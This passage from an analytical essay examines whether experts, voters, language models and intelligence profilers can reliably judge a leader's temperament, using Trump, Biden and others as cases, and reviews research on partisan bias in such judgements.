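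- rambling speech, factual confusion and apparent sleepiness at official events
- claims of unlimited authority, and images of himself as the Pope and as a fighter pilot
- threats of violence, and attacks on political opponents through the courts and the police
- late-night posting on social media, including 150 posts in one night

These observations support different judgments. Confusion and sleepiness could be signs of incapacity, or of tiredness or boredom. Threats of violence are relevant to unfitness, but a president can make them while thinking clearly. Trump's picture of himself as the Pope might reflect a delusion or be a joke meant to annoy people. The signatories said none of this was "political theater" but did not explain how they could tell. They concluded that Trump lacked the capacity to do his job, which is the constitutional test, although much of their evidence was about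 how dangerously he was doing it.

They called the statement medical rather than political, and said they included both Republicans and Democrats. One signatory, the psychiatrist Henry David Abraham, told the BMJ, a British medical journal, that he was most frightened by "uncontrolled rage" in a man with sole authority over nuclear weapons, according to Medical Brief's *Three dozen senior doctors declare Trump mentally unfit to serve*, which retells the journal's report. This is a claim about temperament. Abraham's training may help him recognize rage, but it gives him no special knowledge of how likely the rage is to lead to a nuclear order.

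White House spokesman Davis Ingle rejected the criticism, calling Trump the "sharpest" president in history and accusing medical professionals of "armchair diagnosis" for political purposes (Binkley, 2026, *Trump spent 3 hours at Walter Reed*). Trump's doctors had reported scores of 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment in 2018 and 2025. The test takes about ten minutes and includes drawing a clock, naming animals and remembering five words.

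A perfect score is evidence against common forms of dementia, and Biden's White House published nothing comparable. But the later score was about a year old by the time of the physicians' statement, and presidents decide which of their medical results the public sees. The test can also miss the early stages of frontotemporal dementia, which may affect behavior before memory. It does not measure temper or willingness to risk other people's lives.

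After Trump's medical examination in May 2026, the White House physician reported that he was in "excellent health". Raskin's second letter (2026), written in June, challenged this by citing the bruises on Trump's hands, the swelling in his legs and the amount of aspirin he takes. These may matter for his physical health, but they are very weak evidence about his judgment.

A week before the physicians' statement, David Nicholl and Trisha Greenhalgh warned doctors in the BMJ against diagnosing Trump from media reports. According to BMJ Group's (2026) summary of their article, they said that nobody could diagnose probable frontotemporal dementia without a full clinical assessment and brain imaging. They still thought that doctors could express concern without making a diagnosis, and they supported an impartial medical assessment. The 36 signatories did not name a disease, which was consistent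 with part of this advice, but they went beyond expressing concern when they concluded, without an examination, that Trump lacked the capacity to serve.

An impartial assessment of Trump could detect dementia or show that it is much less likely, as one of Biden could have in 2024. A finding that Trump is healthy would rebut the claim that he is ill and weaken the claim that he is incapable. It would not address the complaint about his threats to Iran, because a healthy president could have made them too.

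## Measuring a leader's personality without the leader's cooperation

A brain scan cannot measure personality, so it cannot show whether Trump's threats to Iran came from a dangerous temperament. A personality test might help if he answered it honestly, but leaders in office hardly ever take such tests, and any who did would have good reason to give flattering answers. Researchers therefore assess leaders at a distance, from records, speech, conduct and other people's reports. The fifth premise of the argument from temperament is that they can do this well enough to tell a steady leader from a dangerous one.

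A good measure has to be reliable, meaning that different raters, or the same rater at different times, reach about the same score. It also has to be valid, meaning that it measures and predicts what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Leaders are also harder to measure because they employ professionals to manage how they appear.

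### Questionnaires filled in by experts

In the most common method, researchers reword an ordinary personality questionnaire to describe someone else and give it to people who have studied the leader. They add up each rater's answers for each trait and average the totals across raters. Most personality scores for past presidents came from biographers and other scholars in this way.

*How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?* (Joly and Hofmans, 2023) tested how far experts agree about one leader. In April 2018, the researchers asked 11 Belgian journalists and academics who regularly comment on American politics to rate Trump on a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Seven did, and one of the others declined because they were not a psychologist and did not feel competent to rate anyone's personality. Trump should have been an easy case, because he had appeared in the media for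 decades, often without a script, and none of the experts had ever voted in an American election.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The usual standard is an alpha of at least 0.8, with 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows roughly how far apart two experts were on a five-point scale.

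| Trait or facet | Alpha | Typical gap between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 1.3 points |
| Extraversion | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| Openness | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| Emotional stability | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| *Facet:* avoiding antagonism | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| *Facet:* dependability | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| *Facet:* worry and low mood | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| *Facet:* goal-striving | 0.14 | 1.5 |
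| *Facet:* activity | 0.03 | 1.0 |

Of the five broad traits, only agreeableness has an alpha that reaches even the lower threshold. But a low alpha does not always mean that the ratings were far apart. Joly and Hofmans write that the experts differed "tremendously" about how active Trump was, yet their ratings were no further apart than on antagonism. Nearly everyone rated him as active, so even randomly shuffled ratings would have been close together, and alpha is low when the real ratings are not much closer than shuffled ones.

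The disagreement about worry and low mood is real and more relevant to a nuclear crisis. Joly and Hofmans suggest that people agree most about traits they can observe. People could see Trump quarrel on television, but not whether he worried afterwards.

A much larger survey seems at first to contradict this. Nai, Martínez i Coma and Maier (2019), in *Donald Trump, Populism, and the Age of Extremes*, collected ratings of 104 candidates in 47 national elections from 875 scholars, whom they contacted shortly after each vote. On a scale from 0 to 4, Trump's average score for emotional stability was 0.43, compared with 1.65 for 21 other populists and 2.46 for mainstream candidates.

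The survey used only two questions for each of the Big Five traits. On emotional stability, nearly all of Trump's 28 raters denied that he was calm (average 0.11, standard deviation 0.31). They were much more divided over whether he was "anxious, easily upset" (average 3.25, standard deviation 1.27), perhaps because someone can be easily upset without being anxious. Together, the two surveys suggest that experts agree more about outbursts they have seen than about fears they have to infer. Since anger and fear may affect a leader's choices differently, a single score for emotional stability can hide which of the two a leader is prone to.

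Nai and colleagues say they measured candidates' reputations, not their personalities. Theresa May, then the British prime minister, scored high on psychopathy, which the survey measured by asking whether a candidate lacked remorse and was callous. In July 2016, a member of Parliament had asked May whether she would authorize a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, and she had said yes. Any raters who remembered this answer may have counted it as callousness, although a prime minister who wants to deter an attack has little choice but to give it.

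The researchers checked the experts' scores against press descriptions of 53 candidates and found a close match. They also asked students in Amsterdam to rate four leaders. The students' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.97 for Trump, 0.89 for Angela Merkel, 0.85 for Geert Wilders and 0.76 for Mark Rutte. So the survey captured a widely shared impression, but the experts and students had probably read much the same press coverage, and their agreement cannot show that the impression was right.

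### Why more raters do not remove a shared mistake

Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable. For conscientiousness, a standard formula implies that the average of the seven Belgian experts' ratings has a reliability of about 0.77, compared with 0.32 for one expert. But the formula counts everything the raters have in common as a fact about the leader, including any mistake they all make because they saw the same misleading clip.

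Suppose that each rater's score is the leader's true score plus an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are unrelated, the average of k raters has an error variance of 1/k, which is 0.1 for 10 raters and 0.005 for 200. Now suppose, to use an invented figure, that any two raters' errors correlate at 0.4. The error variance of the average is then

(k + 0.4k(k − 1)) ÷ k² = 0.4 + 0.6/k

This is 0.46 with 10 raters and 0.403 with 200, so adding 190 raters makes very little difference. Even an unlimited number of such raters would do no better than two or three with unrelated errors.

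A rater with a different source of information helps much more. Suppose that a former colleague's errors also have a variance of 1 but are unrelated to the experts' errors. If we give the colleague's rating and the mean of 10 experts' ratings equal weight, the error variance falls to (0.46 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.365, which is lower than with 200 experts and no colleague.

Raters can make the same errors because of press coverage, hindsight or common political loyalties, and a leader can also mislead them all deliberately. Many Americans in the 1950s thought Eisenhower was a genial man who left the details to others. The political scientist Fred Greenstein later used Eisenhower's private papers to argue that this was partly an act and that Eisenhower followed the details of policy closely. People who worked with Eisenhower also knew that he had a fierce temper. Journalists asked to describe his personality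 in 1955 might have agreed closely with one another and still been wrong.

### Coding what leaders say

Other researchers score leaders' personalities from their own words. The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed leadership trait analysis, which scores seven characteristics, including distrust of others, self-confidence and the need for power. To score another, "conceptual complexity", coders compare how often a leader uses words such as "possibly" and "for example" with how often they use words such as "absolutely" and "certainly". Müller (2026) applied the method to Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Alice Weidel.

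Another method, operational code analysis, concentrates on verbs. Kesgin and McCormick (2025), in *Introducing the American Women Political Leaders' Operational Codes Dataset*, describe its three main scores: how friendly the leader thinks the political world is, how much control the leader claims over events, and how cooperative the leader's own strategy is. Software finds each verb, notes whether the speaker's side or someone else is acting, and classifies the action as cooperative or hostile. Consider this invented speech:

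"We offered our neighbors a treaty. They rejected it and threatened our ports. Our allies have promised to help. We support peace, but we will resist any attack."

| Verb | Who acts | Type of action |
|---|---|---|
| offered | speaker's side | cooperative |
| rejected | others | hostile |
| threatened | others | hostile |
| promised | others | cooperative |
| support | speaker's side | cooperative |
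| resist | speaker's side | hostile |

We score the speaker's strategy by subtracting the hostile share of the speaker's own actions from the cooperative share, which gives 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. The same calculation for other people's actions gives −0.33, which means the speaker sees the world as fairly unfriendly. The speaker's side carries out three of the six actions, so the score for control is 0.5.

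Now suppose a speechwriter changes "resist any attack" to "protect our people", which a coder would probably classify as cooperative. The score for strategy rises from 0.33 to 1, although the policy is the same. One change in wording matters much less in a real study, which may use hundreds of speeches, but a speechwriter's habits could affect every speech.

The scores mean little until researchers compare them with those of other leaders. Kesgin and McCormick calculated average scores for 52 American women politicians from 563 speeches, because earlier comparison groups were mostly men. The women claimed more control over events than the average president since 1945. A woman who seems unusually sure of her power compared with past presidents might therefore be typical of women in Congress.

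Software gives the same text the same score every time, so reliability is less of a concern than validity. The method assumes that leaders' words reflect their beliefs and that their beliefs guide their actions. Hitler gave a conciliatory speech about peace in May 1933, and a verb count would have scored it as cooperative. Researchers who use operational codes usually prefer prepared speeches, which they think reveal a leader's beliefs better than spontaneous remarks. Prepared speeches may suit the study of foreign policy beliefs, but they leave out most of the evidence about self-control. Hermann preferred interviews for this reason, though politicians rehearse those too. Nai and colleagues add that conventions for political speech differ across languages and cultures, so scores from two countries may not be comparable.

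### What language models have added

*Measuring Politicians' Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis* (Birkenmaier and Lechner, 2025) examines whether language models can replace human coders. The researchers used models to detect two traits, agency (the drive to get ahead) and communion (the drive to get along), in sentences from speeches, interviews and Facebook posts by 46 leading German politicians. For example, "I am a born leader" signals agency, while a sentence that expresses understanding for disadvantaged people signals communion.

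Three people first coded 1,000 sentences, with reliability (alpha) between 0.70 and 0.78. They found no strong sign of either trait in 94 per cent of the sentences. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, then scored 0.77 out of 1 against human coding, on a measure that combines the share of signs a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct. This is useful because a model can code far more text than a team of people can, and apply the same instructions throughout.

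The researchers also applied the method to the September 2024 debate between Trump and Kamala Harris. Of Trump's sentences that signaled either trait, 63 per cent signaled agency, compared with 41 per cent of Harris's. They took this as confirmation that Trump projects more agency. But only about 10 per cent of Trump's sentences signaled either trait, compared with 23 per cent of Harris's. Agency therefore appeared in about 6 per cent of all Trump's sentences and 9 per cent of all Harris's, so by this measure Harris projected more of it.

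Birkenmaier and Lechner accept that their method cannot separate a politician's real disposition from a deliberate performance. One of their examples of a clear personality cue is Trump's remark "I am a very stable genius". A model can record that he made this claim but cannot determine whether he is stable. This limitation does not affect their purpose, which is to measure the personality that politicians present to the public, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how a president would behave on a private call.

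Language models make shared errors too. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed three published studies, including this one, using other defensible methods, and report that the findings varied with the method. They also warn that a program's classification mistakes are seldom random. If a model misreads a certain style of speech, giving it more sentences will not correct the mistake.

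Researchers also cannot easily hide a speaker's party from a model. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two widely used models could identify people's politics even from conversations that were not explicitly political. A model may therefore still treat Democrats and Republicans differently after researchers remove the speaker's name from a transcript.

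### Intelligence profiles

Intelligence agencies have sources that academics lack, such as intercepted conversations, defectors and diplomats who have met the leader. Their analysts combine these with speeches and a biography to describe how the leader is likely to respond to pressure or flattery. Before the Camp David talks in 1978, the CIA gave Jimmy Carter profiles of the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, and the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat. Carter later praised the profiles, which suggests they were useful to him, though he might have learned as much from a good briefing on the two men's politics.

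Outsiders cannot measure the reliability of these profiles, since the agencies keep most of them secret and do not publish comparisons between analysts. Secret sources can also mislead. In 1993 the CIA told members of Congress that Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the exiled president of Haiti, had received psychiatric treatment at a hospital in Montreal. Reporters who contacted the hospital found it had no record of him. The officers who had overthrown Aristide wanted Americans to think he was unstable, so any information from Haiti's army needed extra checking.

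### Colleagues and the life record

People who have worked with a leader see behavior that never reaches television, but many of them are not impartial. Renshon advises analysts to consider each informant's relationship with the candidate, and notes that some parents have claimed to see presidential qualities in their children at a very early age. He also recommends collecting these reports before a campaign begins, when informants are less influenced by the prospect of the person becoming president.

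Renshon suggests that an analyst check whether an anecdote is accurate, whether it represents a pattern and whether the behavior had consequences. The analyst still has to work out what the behavior means. In Renshon's view, Bill Clinton's anger passes the three checks because many accounts describe it and it affected his work. But the stories alone do not explain what part anger played in his personality. Advisers might see his shouting as a loss of control or as a way to let off steam before making a careful decision.

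The life record covers a much longer period. For every office a candidate has held, Renshon would ask about successes, setbacks, decisions and crises, including whether the candidate was calm, anxious or reassuring to others during the crises. These questions are especially useful for former governors, who have made decisions in emergencies. Past behavior is a good guide to a single act only when the situations are similar, and a prison riot at least shares urgency, incomplete information and risk to lives with a nuclear decision.

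A life is also harder to stage than a speech. Renshon points out that it is difficult to act out of character for long. Court files, old colleagues and official papers may also contradict the campaign's version of a candidate's life. Candidates still try to shape that version with memoirs and films such as Clinton's "The Man from Hope", which Renshon treats as evidence of how they want to appear.

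The life record's weakness is that two biographers can draw different conclusions from it. When a politician changes course after a defeat, one may see flexibility and the other a lack of convictions. Renshon sensibly warns against reading much into single facts and prefers broad patterns, but analysts are still free to decide which facts form a pattern.

### Forecasts and what happened next

The best test of a profile is whether it predicts something its author did not already know. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a profile of Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. He considered several ways Hitler's life might end and judged suicide the most likely. He was right, but Hitler had threatened to kill himself before, so Langer could have made the prediction without a theory of Hitler's childhood.

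In 1972 the political scientist James David Barber warned that Nixon might cling to a disastrous course when he felt threatened, and Watergate made Barber famous. He also placed Carter among the presidents with the most promising characters, but voters removed Carter after one term. Jerrold Post, who had founded the CIA's profiling unit, told Congress in December 1990 that Saddam Hussein was a calculating man who could reverse course to save himself. Saddam stayed in Kuwait until a war forced him out. Post had said only that Saddam could reverse course, so it is hard to tell whether Post was wrong.

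In 2019, Nai and colleagues made a more detailed forecast that Trump's presidency would bring further policy successes, fairly successful management of short-term crises, impulsive decisions, scandals and high staff turnover. They also pointed to the link between narcissism and impeachment, and the House of Representatives impeached Trump later that year and again in 2021. But they wrote two years into his presidency, when someone with no theory of personality could have predicted more of the same. The prediction about crises is hard to score because Americans still disagree about how well he handled the pandemic.

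These cases show that profiles are sometimes right, but not how often. People remember Langer and Barber because of their successes, and there is no full list of the profiles that failed. To test profiling fairly, researchers would have to publish forecasts for many leaders in advance, then compare them with forecasts by people who knew only each leader's country, party and circumstances. David Winter's scoring of inaugural addresses comes fairly close to such a test, but he measured presidents' need for power, which is not the same as self-control.

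### Ambition, integrity and relatedness

Renshon proposes that voters and journalists judge candidates on three parts of character. Ambition is the desire and ability to pursue one's purposes. Integrity means developing ideals and living by them, even when that means losing something. Relatedness is how a person deals with others, including whether he or she tends to move toward people, away from them or against them. Renshon does not think ambition is a fault, because nobody becomes president without a lot of it. He asks whether a candidate is ambitious in order to pursue ideals or uses ideals to further his or her ambition.

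Questionnaires probably measure relatedness best, since the Belgian experts agreed well about Trump's antagonism. But the experts were judging how he treated people in public. Renshon also asks how candidates treat people they do not need, and a junior aide is more likely to know this than a foreign academic.

Ambition is hard to measure. The experts agreed poorly about goal-striving, and a language model used to detect agency will mostly pick out sentences in which candidates say they want to lead, which every candidate has to say. Renshon thinks he can tell very high ambition from moderate ambition but admits that ranking two very ambitious people is difficult. Nearly every serious candidate for president is very ambitious, which limits how much ambition can help voters choose between them.

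No score based on speeches can measure integrity, because the analyst has to compare what a politician said with what he or she did when keeping to it required sacrifice. The life record can show this, as when a senator voted against a popular war and then lost the next election. Even then, supporters and opponents may disagree about whether the vote was principled or stubborn. Renshon offers broad categories and a long list of questions rather than a scoring system, so it is unclear how often two analysts using his framework would agree.

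Renshon treats temperament separately from ambition, integrity and relatedness. He does not think occasional outbursts mean much by themselves, and asks how often they happen, what provokes them, whether the candidate recovers quickly or holds grudges, and whether he or she belittles people who cannot answer back. He also asks whether the candidate knows about the problem and has found ways to control it. Before a governor or senator announces a campaign for president, reporters could put these questions to 20 people who have worked for the politician in different jobs, including some who left on good terms.

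## Partisan bias in judgements of leaders

The sixth premise of the argument from temperament is that people who judge leaders are not merely expressing their politics. Most people who have worked for a politician belong to that politician's party, and the reporters who interview them have political views too. Partisan bias means judging the same evidence differently according to the party of the person judged. To detect it, researchers need raters from both parties, and preferably leaders from both. The 1964 survey of psychiatrists could not test the premise because the editors of *Fact* asked only about Goldwater. The 2016 election gave researchers a good opportunity to test it.

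### What each camp of voters saw

In *Dr. Jekyll or Mr. Hyde?* (2018), Campbell, Hyatt and colleagues had 120 Clinton voters and 118 Trump voters rate Trump on the 30 facets of the Big Five. The two groups agreed only modestly. Clinton voters rated him as much more antagonistic and less conscientious than Trump voters did, while Trump voters mainly described him as extraverted and emotionally stable. Yet both groups' descriptions scored high on narcissism and psychopathy when compared with expert profiles of personality disorders.

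The two camps may have given Trump similar psychopathy scores because they saw different traits in him. An outgoing man who never worries fits the fearless side of psychopathy, and an antagonistic, careless one fits the impulsive side. The camps disagreed about whether Trump is calm, which is the question that matters most in a nuclear crisis.

*Voter Perceptions of President Donald Trump's Personality Disorder Traits* found more agreement between liberals and conservatives. Shortly after the election, 219 liberals and conservatives watched either a flattering or an unflattering set of campaign videos and then rated Trump on traits of 14 personality disorders. Their ratings varied with their politics but not with which videos they watched. Both groups still put the traits in much the same order (an intraclass correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they disagreed mainly about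 how strong the traits were.

*Voters’ Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton* (Jose, Roseman and colleagues, 2025) asked 154 Clinton voters and 159 Trump voters in early 2017 to rate both candidates on 17 items from a psychopathy checklist. Scores run from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated the survey with 297 other voters in February 2020.

| Raters | Trump, 2017 | Clinton, 2017 | Trump, 2020 | Clinton, 2020 |
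|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton voters | 4.24 | 2.08 | 4.37 | 2.12 |
| Trump voters | 2.79 | 3.37 | 2.97 | 3.43 |

Clinton voters and Trump voters each thought the other side's candidate was more psychopathic. Ordinary voters' ratings clearly depend a great deal on their politics, but in 2017 Clinton voters rated the candidates 2.16 points apart, while Trump voters rated them only 0.58 apart. Clinton voters may have been more biased, or Trump may really have had more psychopathic traits, which would widen the gap for his opponents and narrow it for his supporters.

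### Whether experts do better

For *Perceived personality and campaign style of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump* (2018), Nai and Maier asked 75 experts on American politics about the two candidates. The experts rated Clinton high on conscientiousness and emotional stability, and Trump very low on both. *Personality profiles of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump* (Wright and Tomlinson, 2018) compared these ratings with those of 354 ordinary Americans. The experts rated Trump much as Clinton voters did, but even lower on conscientiousness and agreeableness. They also rated him lower than political moderates did on those two traits and on emotional stability.

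In an interview for Dolan's (2018) *Study suggests the experts analyzing Trump’s personality ‘are basically Clinton voters’*, Wright said that experts "are just as politically biased as everyone else" and that he would trust the moderates most. He also said that a reviewer had first rejected the paper, calling it "ludicrous" that Trump voters rated Trump above Clinton on conscientiousness. The reviewer had misunderstood the paper, which was about what voters believed, even if they were wrong.

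But the comparison cannot show that the experts were biased, because their ratings would also resemble those of Clinton voters if Clinton voters were right. The moderates are a doubtful benchmark too, because people in the middle of a political scale have no special insight into personality. Even moderates rated Clinton as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than Trump, though by a smaller margin.

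Nai and Maier replied with seven datasets. Three contain ratings of Trump's personality by 1,218 Americans recruited online, 200 American scholars of elections and politics, and 201 students in Amsterdam. The other four cover Americans' feelings about Trump and his party, and ratings of Merkel, Rutte and Wilders. The scholars placed themselves at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The next table compares the scores that left-leaning and right-leaning raters in each group gave Trump, on a scale from 1 to 7.

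| Raters | Emotional stability: left | Right | Gap | Conscientiousness: left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 1.84 | 3.76 | 1.92 | 2.25 | 5.02 | 2.77 |
| American scholars | 1.49 | 1.89 | 0.40 | 1.85 | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| Dutch students | 1.98 | 2.85 | 0.87 | 2.49 | 3.42 | 0.93 |

Politics divided the scholars much less than the public. Nai and Maier estimate that a scholar's rating of Trump's emotional stability rose by 0.14 for each point further right the scholar was on the political scale. If the average scholar had been at the midpoint of that scale, the average rating would have been about 1.84 instead of 1.59, which is still very low. The scholars' left-wing views, at least as measured on this scale, therefore explain little of why they rated him so low.

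However, only 14 of the 200 scholars leaned right. Nai and Maier put the left-right difference on emotional stability at 0.24 standard deviations, using a formula that assumes groups of equal size. With the actual group sizes of 127 and 14, the difference is about 0.40, and the true figure could be from zero to nearly a full standard deviation. Left-right position is also an imperfect measure of hostility to Trump, since some conservative academics disliked him as much as their liberal colleagues did. A better test would compare scholars who voted for him with those who voted against him, if researchers could find enough who voted for him.

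The public's ratings are more informative than the partisan gaps suggest, because people have little partisan reason to mark down their own side's president. Right-leaning Americans gave Trump an average of 3.76 for emotional stability, slightly below the middle of the scale. This is stronger evidence about his temper than a lower rating from Democrats. The Trump voters in *Dr. Jekyll or Mr. Hyde?*, however, described him as emotionally stable. The results may differ because some right-leaning people had not voted for him, or because the two questionnaires were different.

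### Whether foreign raters settle it

Nai and Maier argue that Dutch students should be largely free of American partisanship, and the students rated Trump much as the scholars did. Joly and Hofmans chose Belgian experts for a similar reason. Foreigners have no American vote to justify or party to defend, but their ratings can still differ by political leaning. The left-right gap in the Dutch students' ratings was nearly half as large as the American public's on emotional stability, and a third as large on conscientiousness.

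The Dutch right is also a poor substitute for the American right. In 2017 the Pew Research Center found that 17 per cent of people in the Netherlands had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, down from 92 per cent for Obama. A group that includes hardly any admirers of Trump can agree about him without being impartial. In the Philippines, 69 per cent had confidence in Trump. If students in Manila and Amsterdam gave him the same scores, local opinion would be a much less likely explanation for those scores.

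The Dutch students' ratings of Wilders are better evidence for Nai and Maier's view, because he was a divisive politician in the students' own country, yet left-leaning and right-leaning students described him in similar terms. This suggests that strong partisan disagreement is not inevitable, though Nai and Maier acknowledge that their data cover too few countries to test whether polarization causes such disagreement.

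### Left and right

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 Americans to test whether liberals and conservatives differ in partisan bias. In each experiment, people judged nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. In one, both Democrats and Republicans liked a welfare policy more when told that most of their own party in Congress supported it than when told that most of the other party did. The average correlation between whether information suited people's politics and how favorably they judged it was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, each equivalent to about half a standard deviation. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

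Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed this conclusion in *False Equivalence*. They argued that researchers had chosen topics for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between left and right, and that other research finds better reasoning habits among liberals. They also denied that the experiments measured irrational bias, because it can be rational to judge new information in light of existing beliefs.

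Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, answered with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

People's earlier beliefs belong in the old odds. If people also rate evidence as weak because it contradicts those beliefs, they count the beliefs twice, and in the extreme case no evidence could change their minds. Ditto and colleagues therefore included only experiments in which people judged the information itself, and left out those that measured only people's general opinions afterwards.

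This reply is a good one when people can judge the strength of the evidence themselves, as when they read a full description of a study's methods. Baron and Jost's argument is stronger when the quality of the evidence is uncertain. If an anonymous aide says that a famously patient president threw a telephone at someone, it is reasonable to doubt the aide. Much of the evidence about leaders' tempers is similarly uncertain, so a partisan difference in whom people believe is not always a sign of bias.

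Democrats and Republicans can be equally biased on average but differ on particular subjects. *Partisan Bias in Responses to Sexual Misconduct Allegations Against Male Politicians* reports an experiment with 301 Democrats and 301 Republicans in which only the Republicans judged an allegation differently according to the accused man's party. According to PsyPost's *Republican voters show leniency toward moral misconduct by party members*, the political scientist David Redlawsk also found that Republicans wanted to punish their own party's offenders less, while Democrats made no such distinction. But such differences can depend on the example. PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* describes two studies. The parties differed in the first but behaved almost identically in the second, which used different undemocratic acts.

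None of these experiments was about temper or nuclear weapons. If the two camps in the survey by Jose and colleagues were equally biased, we can separate bias from a real difference. Let D be how much more psychopathic Trump really was than Clinton on the survey's scale, and B how far each camp favored its own candidate. Clinton voters rated Trump 2.16 higher than Clinton, so D + B = 2.16. Trump voters rated Clinton 0.58 higher than Trump, so B − D = 0.58. This gives a B of 1.37 and a D of 0.79. On this assumption, bias was large, but there was also a real difference. If there was no real difference, Clinton voters must have been nearly four times as biased as Trump voters. We cannot determine from the ratings alone which is true, and neither calculation allows for errors that both camps shared.

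### Who thinks they are objective

Ditto and colleagues also asked 951 visitors to a psychology website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Members of each party thought it fitted the other party much better. Michael Schwalbe, Geoffrey Cohen and Lee Ross studied this "objectivity illusion" during the 2016 campaign. Supporters of Clinton and of Trump each believed that their own side had reached its views through sound reasons and that the other side was biased. Supporters with the strongest illusion later gave more one-sided judgments of the presidential debates, even after the researchers allowed for how partisan those supporters had been at the start.

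People in both parties also overstate how bad their opponents are. In *Double Standards and Moral Misperceptions Among Political Partisans*, Buterbaugh, Ng and Gawronski (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans each saw the other side as more spiteful and readier to support political violence, though double standards did not appear on every measure. An expert's sincere belief that he is being objective is therefore weak evidence that he is, and the same is true of critics who say the experts are biased.

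### When it is one's own candidate

In an ABC News/Ipsos poll in February 2024, 73 per cent of Democrats said Biden, then 81, was too old for another term, while only 35 per cent of Republicans said the same of Trump, who was 77. Some of this difference may have been reasonable, since Biden was older and looked frailer. Politicians were less consistent. Biden's aides had dismissed worries about his age, but four days after he withdrew, Kamala Harris's campaign issued a statement calling Trump "old and quite weird". Many Republicans who had said Biden was too old were content to elect Trump, who would be 82 at the end of his term.

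Voters can defend a candidate by denying a fault or by deciding that it matters less. Most Democrats said Biden was too old, yet many planned to vote for him. Many right-leaning Americans did not think Trump especially stable but supported him anyway. Neither choice is necessarily biased, because voters have to compare candidates and may reasonably accept a bad temper or old age in exchange for better policy.

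Partisan bias is easier to suspect when a group suddenly changes its general standard for leaders. In 2011, 30 per cent of white evangelical Protestants, most of whom vote Republican, told the Public Religion Research Institute that a politician who behaves immorally in private can still act ethically in office. In October 2016, when Trump was the Republican candidate, 72 per cent said so. The question was about private morality rather than temper, but it did not mention any candidate, and it is hard to think of a reason other than Trump's candidacy for so large a change in five years.

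Supporters' views of a leader can worsen despite partisan loyalty. *Teflon Trump?* (Nai and Maier, 2021) compared four surveys of Americans taken between November 2018 and May 2020. The average view of Trump's personality hardly changed, but strong Republicans' view of it became more negative. Each survey used different people, so this change may reflect differences in which Republicans took part. But Jose and colleagues also found that Trump's voters rated him as slightly more psychopathic in 2020 than in 2017. Some of his supporters were evidently responding to what he did.

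### Disagreement without bias

Even a wide gap between the parties does not prove that anyone is biased. People may have seen different evidence, for example if one side's news programs show a president's outbursts and the other's show him comforting hurricane victims. They may also interpret the same evidence with different prior beliefs. Suppose one voter thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a candidate panics under pressure, and another thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. Both then learn of an incident that is three times as likely if he does panic as if he does not. By Bayes' theorem, the first voter should move to 25 per cent and the second to 75 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap has grown from 40 points to 50. For similar reasons, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* warns that a study cannot demonstrate biased reasoning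 merely by showing that partisans fail to converge.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree because their values differ. Two voters may both expect a president to make frightening threats, and one may welcome this because she thinks threats deter enemies. They disagree about which temperament a leader should have, and better measurement would not end that disagreement.

One side may also be right. Democrats were more willing than Republicans to believe that Nixon had covered up the Watergate burglary, and the tapes proved them correct. Before the June 2024 debate, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to say that Biden had declined, and the debate confirmed that he had. In both cases, many people probably believed the truth partly because it suited them. Showing that they were biased would show that they could easily have been wrong, but not that they were.

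### The swap test and false balance

A simple way to test for bias is to describe the same conduct by a leader, change only the leader's party, and see whether people's judgements change. The experiments that Ditto and colleagues collected show each version to different people, so nobody can adjust their answers to look consistent. These experiments can detect average bias in a group but cannot identify which members are biased. A person can also imagine the swap, but if she is biased about a president's threats, she may be equally biased in guessing how she would have reacted to the same threats from a president of the other party.

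The test works badly when the other side has no comparable conduct to swap in. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab compared reactions to sexual misconduct allegations against Harvey Weinstein, a film producer who gave money to Democrats, and Bill O'Reilly, a conservative television host. Conservatives favored their own side more than liberals did, but the researchers acknowledged that differences between the two cases might explain the result.

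Presidential threats raise the same difficulty. The nearest Democratic match for Trump's threat to Iran's civilization may be Harry Truman's warning to Japan on 6 August 1945 to expect "a rain of ruin from the air". Someone who condemns Trump and excuses Truman should be able to name a difference other than party. One is that Japan had attacked the United States and Congress had declared war. Another counts against Truman, who had just destroyed a city and was about to destroy a second. People can disagree about how much these differences matter without being partisan, so swapping Truman for Trump does not clearly show whether a judgement is biased.

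Fear of seeming partisan can cause the opposite error, false balance, where different leaders are treated as alike to look fair. Suppose two candidates' true scores for self-control are 2 and 5 out of 7, and a cautious journalist gives them both 3.5. The journalist has erased a difference that voters needed to know about. A biased journalist who scored them 1 and 6 would exaggerate the difference but still rank them correctly.

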